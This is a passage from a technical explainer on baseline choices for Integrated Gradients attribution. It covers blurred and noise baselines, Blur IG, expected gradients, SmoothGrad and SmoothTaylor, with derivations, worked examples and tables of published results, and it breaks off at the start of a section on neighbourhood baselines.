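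A very large σ brings back colour blindness. Applying the three-point average repeatedly to the row of six pixels brings every value close to the row's mean, 1/2. The baseline becomes constant, and any pixel with that value scores zero, as the two middle pixels would in the row 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1. For a photograph, the limit is a uniform image in the photograph's average colour, so the colour that scores zero changes from one photograph to the next.

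This limit also depends on how the software handles the border. Reflecting the picture at its edges preserves the average colour. If the software instead treats everything outside the frame as black, a heavy blur mixes in black from all sides, and the baseline approaches the black image that the blur was supposed to replace.

Between the two extremes, σ determines the size of the areas that the blur removes. The blur barely changes the interior of a uniform patch much wider than σ, so the interior receives attribution close to zero. A patch much narrower than σ blends into its surroundings and can receive attribution throughout. Sturmfels and colleagues used σ = 20 in their comparison and called such choices "somewhat arbitrary". Because σ is measured in pixels, the same value also blurs a larger copy of the same photograph less.

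### Blur Integrated Gradients

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduced Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), which changes the path as well as the starting point. IG with a blurred baseline fades from one blurred image to the sharp one, so every image in between contains some fine detail. Blur IG gradually reduces the blur instead, so coarse shapes appear before fine detail.

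Let B(α) be the photograph blurred at level α, with B(0) = x. In their formula α equals 2σ². The score of pixel i is

BlurIGᵢ(x) = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( B(α) ) × dBᵢ/dα dα

with α running from infinity down to 0. The first factor is the model's gradient at the blurred image. The second is the rate at which pixel i changes as the blur changes, and it replaces the fixed difference term of IG. The chain rule again makes the scores add up to the change in output from one end of the path to the other.

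Gaussian blur obeys the diffusion equation, which also describes heat spreading through a metal plate:

dB/dα = ¼ ∇²B

Blur IG multiplies each gradient by the Laplacian of the blurred image. Edge detectors use the same quantity, so the formula favors edges at every level of blur. A pixel deep inside a uniform area can receive credit only when the blur is strong enough to spread the area's edge to it.

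Xu and colleagues justify the path with a principle from scale-space theory, the study of images at successive levels of blur. The principle is that a change meant to remove information from the input should not create new features. Their causality axiom requires that, as the blur increases, no local peak gets brighter and no local dip gets darker. For example, a strip with brightness u² + 1 at position u has a dip at u = 0, where its brightness is 1. Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ changes the brightness to u² + 1 + σ², so the dip gets brighter. Fading the strip to black multiplies its brightness by a number below 1, so the dip gets darker, which violates the axiom. Mixing in random noise can add new peaks and dips.

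Xu and colleagues then cite a theorem by Tony Lindeberg, which shows that among methods that blur by taking weighted averages, only the Gaussian is symmetric, varies continuously with the level of blur, satisfies causality, and makes two successive blurs equivalent to one stronger blur. The theorem does not compare blurring with other ways of removing information, and it applies to the brightness of the image, not the network's response to it. When Xu and colleagues blurred the spectrogram of a violin recording, a sound classifier's top prediction moved from violin to synthesizer, then to singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. They interpret this sequence as a sign that the path is natural. It also shows that blurring can raise the score of a sound absent from the recording, even when it creates no new peaks.

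### How Blur IG performed

The 2020 experiments on images used convolutional networks from the Inception family. In one, the network classified a container as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG from a noise baseline and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified similar containers without such a label as "water jug", which suggests that the label mattered. This evidence is useful because it tests the network's behaviour and not just how the map looks, but it comes from a single example.

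"Attribution in Scale and Space" tested whether the images on the path were natural, using 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 classes. For each photograph, it recorded the last wrong label the network gave before settling on the right one, and measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG from random noise. The difference was barely statistically significant, with a test statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660. WordNet distance is also a questionable measure here. For lemons, the most common wrong label was "ping-pong ball" with Blur IG and "jackfruit" with IG. Jackfruit is closer to lemon in WordNet, though a ping-pong ball looks more like a lemon.

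A larger test compared the maps with regions that people had marked, using boxes around objects in 9,684 ImageNet photographs and outlines of lesions in 141 retinal photographs. AUC is the probability that a pixel inside the marked region scores higher than one outside it. F1 combines the share of the region that the map covers with the share of the map that falls inside the region. XRAI, in the table below, pools IG scores over segments of the image.

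| Method | ImageNet AUC | ImageNet F1 | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, random noise | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| IG, black and white averaged | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.285 |

As Xu and colleagues conclude, Blur IG does better than XRAI and Grad-CAM on the retinal photographs. But its AUC is 0.003 higher than plain IG's, and all three versions of IG score higher than it on F1. Its lead over plain IG is larger on ImageNet, but that test again uses bounding boxes.

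They also acknowledge that Blur IG is biased towards shape. On a photograph of a baboon, Blur IG traced the head and limbs, while IG picked out light areas with a black baseline and the pink face and rump with a greyscale copy as the baseline. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, likewise found that Blur IG's maps tend to follow the silhouettes of objects, and they treat this as an artefact.

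*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) compared eight methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using both a convolutional network and a transformer. Blur IG did best on the convolutional network when the test ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores. That test removed pixels by blurring them (σ = 10), and Blur IG also treats blurred pixels as missing. Another test checked whether the signed scores of a random set of pixels predict how the output changes when those pixels are removed. On the convolutional network, Blur IG scored 0.003 ± 0.004, against 0.020 for IG with a zero baseline. On the transformer, the figures were 0.011 and 0.023. All of these values are low, and they give little reason to trust the signs in a Blur IG map.

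### Whether Blur IG still has a baseline

Xu and colleagues say that Blur IG eliminates the baseline parameter, and *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) likewise describes it as needing no manually supplied reference point. The user no longer has to supply a second image, but still has to set a maximum blur, because no computer can start from infinite blur. Xu and colleagues say that the maximum should be large enough to leave the image "information-less". This criterion is much the same as the 2017 paper's "complete absence of signal", and they give no better way to test whether an image meets it.

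The photograph at maximum blur is the baseline, and the scores add up to f(x) minus the output on that image. In an additive model, the path makes no difference at all. As with IG, each pixel's score depends only on where its value starts and ends:

BlurIGᵢ(x) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x'ᵢ)

Here x' is the photograph at maximum blur, and any pixel that x' happens to match scores zero.

The two methods can differ when pixels interact. Take the row 1, 1/2, 1, 0, 0, 1/2, whose mean is 1/2, and start from a blur heavy enough to make every value 1/2. On the straight-line path, pixel 2 stays at 1/2 and scores zero. On the blur path, averaging with its bright neighbours raises it to about 5/6 before it returns to 1/2. If the gradient is larger on the way up than on the way down, the pixel gets a positive score. Blur IG can therefore give a positive score to a pixel that matches its baseline, but that score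 depends on how the neighbours affect the pixel's value along the path.

Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the blurred baseline may matter more than the path. They scored attribution maps by the difference between the results of restoring and deleting the highest-ranked pixels, where higher is better. On ImageNet with ResNet18, IG from black scored 0.159 and Blur IG scored 0.312. In a separate run on 500 photographs, they kept IG's straight path but replaced the black baseline with a blurred copy of the input, which raised the score from 0.156 to 0.304. The runs were not designed for this comparison, but changing only the baseline raised the score by nearly as much as the gap between IG and Blur IG. However, their own Spectral IG, which restores the largest components of the difference between baseline and input first, did better from black than from a blurred copy.

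The maximum blur also affects how accurately software computes the integral. Kim and colleagues ran Blur IG with a maximum σ of 35 and 200 steps. If the steps are evenly spaced in α, as in the approximation that Xu and colleagues give, the first image after the sharp one has a σ of about 2.5. Nearly all the detail that identifies a Maltese dog would appear in that single step. With even spacing in σ, about 14 steps would cover the same range.

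## Random-noise baselines and averages over them

A blurred baseline hides smooth areas because it takes each pixel's value from the pixels around it. Uniform noise avoids this because it does not depend on the photograph at all. To make a uniform baseline, the software draws every pixel independently from the valid range, with all values equally likely. The Gaussian baseline does depend on the photograph x, since it adds noise to each of its pixels:

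x' = x + ε

Each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* proposes uniform and Gaussian noise baselines as alternatives to a blurred image. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* rules out a black baseline for skin lesion images and uses both noise baselines instead, with σ = 1 for the Gaussian one.

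### The speckle from a single draw

On a scale from 0 to 1, a uniformly random baseline value has a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of any given pixel whose value is between 0.05 and 0.95. For a pixel of value 0.8, this means landing between 0.75 and 0.85. In a greyscale photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, about 5,000 pixels will have a difference term smaller than 0.05, and most of them will score close to zero.

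Suppose a patch contains five identical pixels and the model adds them up, so every gradient is 1. One draw might give these scores.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Score | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.75 | −0.12 | 0.25 |

The pixels have the same value and the same effect on the output, so all the variation in their scores comes from the baseline. Across a whole photograph, this variation appears as faint dots scattered over areas that should look even, and drawing a new random baseline moves the dots.

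Gaussian noise can make this worse, because it keeps the baseline close to the input. With σ = 0.2, about 20% of pixels get a baseline value within 0.05 of their input value.

### Why noise is out of distribution

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in a photograph but are unrelated in uniform noise. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the chance that each of ten noise pixels in a row lies within 0.05 of the one before it is at most 10% per step, or one in a billion over the nine steps. A strip of clear sky contains many such rows. A network trained on photographs has almost certainly never seen an image of uniform noise.

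Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, call uniform noise "an unseen outlier" and conclude that explanations based on it are no more meaningful than those based on a black image, which they also consider an outlier for most trained networks.

Adding Gaussian noise with a small σ to the input produces a baseline closer to a grainy photograph. But the network may still recognise the object in it, as it may after a slight blur, which leaves little difference in output to attribute. A larger σ removes more of the evidence for the object but makes the image less realistic.

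### Averaging over draws

Since the speckle differs from draw to draw, averaging the scores over many draws removes it. The average treats a whole distribution D as the baseline. As Sturmfels and colleagues put it, a missing pixel no longer has the value 0 but an unknown value that follows D. The result is expected gradients (EG), which Erion and colleagues write as a single expectation:

EGᵢ(x; D) = E[ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x' + α(x − x') ) ]

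Here x' is drawn from D and α is uniform between 0 and 1. For a fixed x', averaging over α gives the ordinary IG score. By completeness, the EG scores add up to f(x) − E[f(x')], the model's output on the input minus its average output on the baselines.

The obvious way to compute this is to run IG separately for each baseline. With 100 baselines and 50 steps each, that takes 5,000 gradients. Writing both averages as one expectation allows a cheaper estimate, with only one random position per baseline:

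EGᵢ(x; D) ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ (xᵢ − x'⁽ʲ⁾ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x'⁽ʲ⁾ + α⁽ʲ⁾(x − x'⁽ʲ⁾) )

The sum over k draws needs only k gradients. Erion and colleagues used EG while training a network to penalise undesirable attributions, and found that k = 1 was enough because the errors average out over many training examples. Explaining one prediction requires a much larger k. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500, and observed that EG satisfies completeness less closely than IG does with the same number of samples.

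In the five-pixel patch, a uniform draw has a standard deviation of about 0.29. Averaging over 500 draws reduces the typical error of each score to 0.29/√500, or about 0.013, and all five scores settle near 0.3. The speckle disappears, but the gradients still come from noisy images. Averaging the images instead of the scores would give the network a plain grey picture.

Goh and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They ranked 15 × 15 pixel windows by average absolute score, replaced the top 30 with uniform noise one at a time, and recorded the area under the curve of the network's output. A lower area means that the output depended more on the windows ranked highest. They also measured how much scores differ between adjacent pixels at several image sizes.

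| Baseline | Area, DenseNet121 | Roughness, DenseNet121 | Area, ResNet152 | Roughness, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.63 | 1.52 | 22.87 | 1.51 |
| One noise image | 21.51 | 1.62 | 21.05 | 1.54 |
| Average over five noise images | 21.54 | 1.52 | 20.99 | 1.43 |

Five draws gave smoother maps than one but hardly changed the area. Averaging 225 pixels within each window already removes most of the speckle before the ranking, so little change is expected. The noise baseline's advantage over black is harder to interpret because the test deletes regions by filling them with uniform noise, and so shares that baseline's notion of a missing pixel.

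Averaging requires the user to choose a distribution D instead of a single baseline x', and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem. For simple models, a short calculation is enough to answer their question.

### What the average does in an additive model

In an additive model, the IG score of feature i is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x'ᵢ). The first term does not depend on the baseline, so averaging over D changes only the second:

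EGᵢ(x; D) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(x'ᵢ)]

Only the distribution of feature i itself matters here. Whether D draws neighbouring pixels independently or together makes no difference to an additive model.

For a linear model, gᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ, and the formula becomes

EGᵢ(x; D) = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[x'ᵢ])

For a linear model, averaging IG scores over many baselines gives the same result as using the single baseline E[x'], the average of all the baselines. Uniform noise on [0, 1] has an average of 0.5 for every pixel, so averaging over hundreds of noise images gives almost the same attributions as using one mid-grey image.

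Take the weights (2, 1) and the input (0.5, 0.9). The scores are

2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4

The first feature scores zero even though its weight in the model is twice that of the second. Its score is 0.8 when the baseline value is 0.1 and −0.8 when it is 0.9, and such scores cancel over many draws. Averaging over noise images therefore consistently gives mid-grey pixels scores near zero, whereas a single noise image does this to a random tenth of the pixels.

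Averaging the absolute values of the scores would prevent the cancellation and give the two features 0.5 and 0.41. But these add up to 0.91, while the output differs from its average over the baselines by only 0.4, so completeness fails. The scores also no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

When gᵢ is curved, the pixel value that scores zero shifts. For gᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ², the average of gᵢ over uniform noise is 1/3, so that value is about 0.58 instead of 0.5. If gᵢ is continuous, some value in the range always scores zero.

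Averaging over noise baselines can give the same result as a mid-grey baseline even when features interact. For f = x₁x₂ with the baseline (a, b), the IG score of x₁ is (x₁ − a)(x₂ + b)/2. If a and b are independent, averaging replaces each with 0.5, which gives the mid-grey score. At the input (1, 1), both features score 3/8. The same holds for any sum of products in which no feature appears twice in the same product. Deep networks are not functions of this kind and can respond very differently to noise and plain grey, so the two attribution maps can differ on a real network.

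For the skin lesions, these calculations suggest that a uniform baseline makes the method blind to medium pixels instead of dark ones. That helps if the evidence for melanoma is mostly in the dark pixels, though a dermatologist might also care about the medium-brown parts of a mole.

### Gaussian noise measures curvature

The Gaussian baseline has a different average, because its noise is centred on the input. If nothing restricts the noise to the valid range, E[x'ᵢ] = xᵢ, and the linear formula gives zero for every feature. To find out what remains in a nonlinear model, one needs Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution. If Z is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², then

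E[ Z h(Z) ] = σ² E[ h'(Z) ]

for any function h without jumps whose slope has a finite average size. The left side measures how strongly h(Z) rises and falls with Z, and the right side is the average slope of h, scaled by the variance. For h(Z) = 3Z, both sides equal 3σ².

The proof starts from the derivative of the normal density p, which is p'(z) = −z p(z)/σ². Substituting −σ² p'(z) for z p(z) in the integral for E[Z h(Z)] and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to h. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) states the lemma for several variables, which is the form needed for images.

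Since x' = x + ε, the difference term xᵢ − x'ᵢ equals −εᵢ. A point on the path from x' to x is x + tε, where t = 1 − α is also uniform between 0 and 1. The derivation then runs as follows:

EGᵢ(x) = −E[ εᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x + tε ) ]

= −σ² E[ t × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ( x + tε ) ]

≈ −(σ²/2) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x)

The second line follows from Stein's lemma, and the factor t comes from the chain rule. The last line follows because t averages 1/2, assuming the second derivative barely changes over distances of about σ.

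The Gaussian average therefore measures the curvature of the output in each feature. For f = x₁², the score is −σ² at every input, so x₁ = 10 and x₁ = 0 get the same attribution even though their outputs are 100 and 0. For f = x₁x₂, which is not curved in either feature alone, both scores are zero.

The output of a ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kinks, where the gradient jumps. The result still holds if we replace f with its average over the noise, E[f(x + tε)], which has no kinks. We can differentiate this average by differentiating the normal density instead of the network. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes this technique for functions whose own gradient is unavailable.

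For example, these are the scores at σ = 0.5 for the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has its kink at x = 1.

| Input x | Output | Slope at x | Gaussian EG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | changes from 1 to 0 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.004 |

The score is high only near the kink, so it does not distinguish x = 0, where small changes matter, from x = 2, where they don't. At x = 2, IG with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, so averaging over nearby noise brings back the saturation problem that IG was designed to solve.

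### Whether the Gaussian average is unbiased

Deng and colleagues claim that averaging over several low-variance baselines of this kind further neutralises the bias. This is correct by their criterion, which is that features should differ from the baseline by similar amounts. The average difference is zero for every feature, so no feature gains or loses credit because of its distance from the baseline.

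For f = 2x₁ + x₂, the average scores are both 0 at every input, even though the output depends on both features. The average treats dark and bright pixels equally only because it gives every pixel a score of 0. The scores therefore don't show which features produced a linear model's output, or even the model's weights. The constant shift x' = x + c does reveal the weights, but averaging the scores for c and −c would cancel them too.

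The estimate is also statistically unbiased, but for a linear model the quantity it estimates is zero. Whether an estimator is unbiased also depends on which quantity it is meant to estimate. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, the gradient estimator just mentioned is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for the gradient of the original function.

With a limited number of draws, the computed scores are not exactly zero. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ with σ = 0.2 and 500 draws, the typical error is 2 × 0.2/√500, or about 0.018, for the first feature and 0.009 for the second. A heatmap that plots absolute values and rescales them to the brightest pixel would tend to show the first feature as twice as important as the second. This ratio matches the weights, but the scores are sampling error and shrink towards zero as the number of draws grows.

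Reducing the noise makes the sampling error larger relative to the score, because the curvature term is proportional to σ² and the sampling error to σ. One check is to use every noise sample twice, as ε and as −ε, at the same position on the path. In a linear model the two contributions cancel exactly, and in a network whatever remains comes from curvature. If a map changes drastically under this check, most of it was sampling error.

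### Keeping the noise in range

Sturmfels and colleagues truncate the Gaussian baseline to the valid pixel range and note that it approaches the uniform baseline as σ grows. This is true if the software redraws any value outside the range. If it clips them to the nearest limit instead, very wide noise turns about half the pixels black and the other half white.

Truncation affects many pixels at common noise levels. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to 1,000 ImageNet images, with σ equal to 20% of the pixel range and 50 samples per image. Every image had some pixel values outside the range, and the average proportion was 12.6%.

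Redrawing these values pushes the average baseline towards the middle of the range. For example, a white pixel can only get darker. The table gives the resulting EG scores, xᵢ − E[x'ᵢ], for a linear model with a weight of 1.

| Pixel value | Uniform noise | Gaussian, unrestricted | Gaussian, σ = 0.2, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
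| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |

The truncated version does give a linear model's features some credit, but only because the pixel range is limited. Like uniform noise, it gives no credit to mid-grey pixels, and it gives almost none to any pixel far from both limits of the range.

Zhou and colleagues argue that values outside the range are meaningless and add noise to the maps. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own σ, which at the recommended setting is about 45% of the pixel's distance to the nearest limit. For evenly spread pixel values, this reduces the share of values outside the range from 16% to 1.4%. They designed AdaptGrad for averaging gradients, which involves no difference term. It would be a poor baseline distribution for EG because a pure black or white pixel gets no noise. The baseline would equal the pixel's own value in every draw, so the pixel would always score zero.

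### SmoothGrad

The Gaussian baseline takes its noise from *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced a way of cleaning up gradient maps. The method adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x + ε⁽ʲ⁾ )

This formula has no baseline and no difference term, and the scores need not add up to any particular value. For a linear model, the scores are the weights. Sarpong and Commey write the formula with the absolute value of each gradient, which gives a different result when the gradient changes sign across the noisy copies. If the gradient is +1 for half of the copies and −1 for the other half, the original formula gives 0 and theirs gives 1.

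As the number of samples grows, SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the average of f over the noise. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves this with a version of Stein's lemma that covers ReLU networks. By the same lemma, the score equals the covariance between εᵢ and the output, divided by σ², which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the output as εᵢ varies. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) had already analysed SmoothGrad in terms of the network's higher derivatives, similar to the curvature calculation above.

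Sturmfels and colleagues call Gaussian EG "quite similar" to a variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input, x + ε. The two differences they identify are that EG multiplies the gradient by the noise alone, and that it evaluates the gradient at a random point between the input and the noisy copy rather than always at the noisy copy.

Their formula for Gaussian EG also has a sign error. It multiplies the gradient by +ε, but they define ε as x' − x, so the difference term x − x' is −ε. The symmetry of the noise does not cancel the error, because ε also appears inside the gradient. For f(x) = x² and noise with variance σ², the printed formula gives +σ² on average, while completeness requires f(x) − E[f(x')] = x² − (x² + σ²) = −σ². The error would not be visible in their heatmaps, which plot absolute values.

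Despite their similar formulas, the methods disagree even on the linear model with weights (2, 1) and input (0.5, 0.9).

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| EG, uniform noise | 0 | 0.4 |
| EG, unrestricted Gaussian noise | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad times noisy input | 1 | 0.9 |

The last row is the same as IG with a black baseline, so black pixels again get zero attribution when SmoothGrad is multiplied by the input. The multiplier therefore matters far more than the noise the methods share, and SmoothGrad's success is not evidence for the Gaussian baseline. Deng and colleagues group SmoothGrad with EG, suggesting that low-variance baselines may explain why both work at small noise levels.

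Sturmfels and colleagues suggest a reason why SmoothGrad maps look smooth, though they did not test it. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so a network can depend on one and not use the others. Independent noise would make that information less redundant, so the network could no longer depend on a single pixel from the group.

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) proves a different kind of smoothness. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gradient of the smoothed model changes by at most L/σ per unit, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Two nearly identical photographs therefore get similar maps, and more so with wider noise. The result does not imply that adjacent pixels within one map get similar scores. Wider noise also makes the smoothed model less like the original, which the paper calls a trade-off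 between stability and fidelity.

### SmoothTaylor and the search for a fixed baseline

Goh and colleagues developed SmoothTaylor as a bridge between IG and SmoothGrad. They start from a first-order Taylor approximation around a reference point z, which they call a root:

f(x) ≈ f(z) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (z)

Each term of the sum is a score for one feature. Because they don't know which z to choose, they average over many:

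SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = (1/R) Σᵣ (xᵢ − z⁽ʳ⁾ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( z⁽ʳ⁾ )

They say the roots would ideally lie where the predicted class changes, but roots found by searching the training data might be too far from x for the Taylor approximation to hold. So they use z = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise, and sample between 100 and 200 roots. The noise has to be narrow enough for the approximation to hold and wide enough to average out the gradients of deep networks, which fluctuate almost like white noise from one point to the next.

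This is Gaussian EG with the gradient always measured at the far end of the path. Stein's lemma gives an expected score of

−σ² E[ ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ( x + ε ) ]

or about twice the EG score, and again zero for any linear model. Goh and colleagues' theorem presents the method as a special case of SmoothGrad in which the gradient is multiplied by ε. It contains the same sign error as the Distill formula, since x − z is −ε.

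They also say that SmoothTaylor loosely satisfies completeness, because they choose roots z whose output f(z) is close to f(x). But the Taylor approximation then implies that the scores add up to roughly zero, which is also the weakness of using the slightly brightened photograph as a baseline.

In the SmoothTaylor experiments, SmoothTaylor with a noise level tuned for each image produced less noisy maps than IG and found more of the pixels the network was sensitive to. Deep networks are far from linear, so some of this improvement may reflect real curvature. But the test ranked image regions by absolute score, and where the network is nearly linear, the leftover sampling error is proportional to the size of the gradient, so a map made largely of such errors could still rank regions well. Pairing each ε with −ε would help separate the two explanations.

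Goh and colleagues abandon a fixed baseline because they argue that IG needs a reference that is both consistent across all inputs and close to the data, and that such a baseline "may not exist". Black images and uniform noise are consistent but don't look like photographs, and neither does the average of many photographs. They give no proof, and their argument applies only to a single baseline shared by every input. SmoothTaylor replaces that baseline with a set of roots around each input, but each root is still a reference, and the choice of σ determines how far it is from the input.

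## Averages over training examples and other sets of baselines

Noise baselines are out of distribution. Erion and colleagues' version of expected gradients (EG) instead draws baselines from the training data, so it compares a photograph with other photographs, or a patient with other patients.

Some attribution methods represent a feature's absence by averaging over its values in the dataset. Their proponents say this avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline.

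Using training examples as baselines fixes some of the faults of a zero baseline. In the earlier blood-sugar model, the risk term is 1 at a reading of 0 and is 0 above 70. If every patient in the training data has a reading above 70, a reading of 0 gets an attribution of 1 and an ordinary reading of 90 gets 0, whereas the zero baseline gave them 0 and −1. Blank pixels can also get credit. Suppose a linear model subtracts 1 from its score for "3" when a certain pixel on the left has ink, as it does in 30% of the training digits. In a 3 where that pixel is blank, its attribution is −1 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.3, whereas a black baseline would give 0.

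### The cost and accuracy of sampling

As with noise baselines, each draw of a training example requires one gradient, computed at a random point on the line from that example to the input, so 200 draws take about as much compute as IG with 200 steps.

The result is usually less accurate, though. IG spaces its steps evenly along a single line, and for a smooth model, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error. With an average over random draws, it takes four times as many draws to halve the error.

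Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to a risk score for each year of a patient's age. IG computes the attribution for age exactly in one step. If ages in the training data have a standard deviation of 20 years, a single EG draw has a typical error of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. After 200 draws the error is about 0.03, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 draws.

Erion and colleagues found that, on synthetic data with 60 features, 100 to 200 draws gave attributions close to those from all 1,000 examples. The gradients of an image network can fluctuate much more, so a photograph may need more draws.

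During training, EG needs only one draw per example. Networks train on small batches of data, and Erion and colleagues use the examples in each batch as baselines for one another, which avoids loading extra data. They cite an earlier attempt to train with IG that took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

### The comparison on ImageNet

Erion and colleagues also compared EG with black-baseline IG on ImageNet photographs, using Inception V4 and 200 points for each method. As evidence, they present only one figure of example maps, in which IG fails to highlight black pixels.

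Baseline blindness guarantees that failure. EG can give those pixels credit, but the figure does not show that the network relies on them. To test whether it does, one has to change pixels and measure the output. Erion and colleagues ran such tests on synthetic data, and EG generally did better than IG.

### What an EG score means

In an additive model, a feature's EG score is its effect on this input minus its average effect over the dataset. The score therefore changes with the dataset, even if the model and the patient stay the same. Here are the scores for a patient aged 60 under the linear risk model.

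| Source of the baselines | Average age | Score for age |
|---|---|---|
| Patients of a general practice | 45 | 0.3 |
| Patients of a heart clinic | 60 | 0 |
| Residents of a care home | 80 | −0.4 |

Age raises this patient's risk compared with the general practice and lowers it compared with the care home. Compared with the heart patients, age scores zero because their average age is 60, the same as this patient's, although the model relies on age just as much as in the other two comparisons.

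Expected Gradients (EG) gives little attribution to features with typical values, and none to a feature whose value is the same in the input and every training example. If every training photograph carries the same watermark, the watermark's pixels match the baseline in every draw. They therefore score zero on any photograph with that watermark, even if removing it would change the prediction.

A short calculation extends the idea of a departure from the average to models that are not additive. Write IGᵢ(x; x') for the score of feature i at input x with baseline x'. Exchanging the input and the baseline leaves the line between them unchanged but reverses the sign of the difference term:

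IGᵢ(x'; x) = −IGᵢ(x; x')

If x and x' both come from the same dataset, each pair occurs equally often in both orders. The two orders give opposite scores, so every feature's EG score averages to zero over the dataset. Finding which features matter most overall therefore requires ignoring the signs, so Erion and colleagues average the absolute values.

The sum of the attributions also depends on the dataset. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a "cat" score of 0.98, and its average "cat" score is 0.98 on cats and 0.02 on dogs. If half the baselines are cats and half are dogs, the average score on the baselines is 0.5, and the attributions add up to 0.48. If all the baselines are dogs, the attributions add up to 0.96. The mixed set includes comparisons with other cats, which do little to explain why the network recognised a cat.

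Sometimes the question being asked determines which set of baselines to use. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites work in particle physics by Bardhan and colleagues, who averaged over background events and got more meaningful attributions than with a zero baseline. Background events are the ordinary collisions from which a physicist wants to distinguish a rare signal, so they make a natural comparison. The set of baselines in EG is better described as a hyperparameter with the training data as a convenient default, although Erion and colleagues say that EG eliminates this hyperparameter.

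### Unbiased estimates of different averages

Sampling in Expected Gradients (EG) gives a statistically unbiased estimate for any distribution of baselines, even one that contains only the black image, so an unbiased estimate does not imply that the baselines themselves are unbiased.

For the patient aged 60, as the number of draws grows, an unbiased estimate converges to 0.3 if the baselines come from the general practice and to −0.4 if they come from the care home. The guarantee of unbiasedness holds for every baseline distribution, so it can't be a reason to prefer one. Whether general-practice patients are the right comparison depends on what the doctor wants to know.

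The statistical guarantee of unbiasedness holds only on average over all the sets of baselines that could be drawn. To save time, a user might draw 20 training patients once and reuse them for every explanation. The average age of 20 random patients typically differs from that of the whole dataset by about 4.5 years, which shifts the score for age by about 0.09. The shift is the same for every patient, so averaging over many explanations does not remove it.

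### Whether EG overrates the background

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) that EG often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. In their ImageNet examples, EG highlights areas around the object.

A defender of EG can reply that the maps alone do not show that the background is irrelevant, since a network may well use water to recognise a whale. If the output never depends on a pixel, the gradient for that pixel is zero everywhere, and so is its EG score. EG also did better than IG on both networks in Yang and colleagues' own deletion and insertion tests.

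Some of the highlighting may also come from sampling error, since EG used only 20 draws per photograph in these experiments. Its test scores improved with more draws. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a larger sample is more likely to include images similar to the input, but smaller sampling error would explain the improvement just as well.

I don't think this reply fully answers the objection. A non-zero score shows that the network responds to the background somewhere on the paths, but most points on those paths are blends of two photographs. The network might respond to the background of a blend while ignoring it in the original, and the maps cannot show whether this is happening.

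### Baselines from the input's neighbourhood

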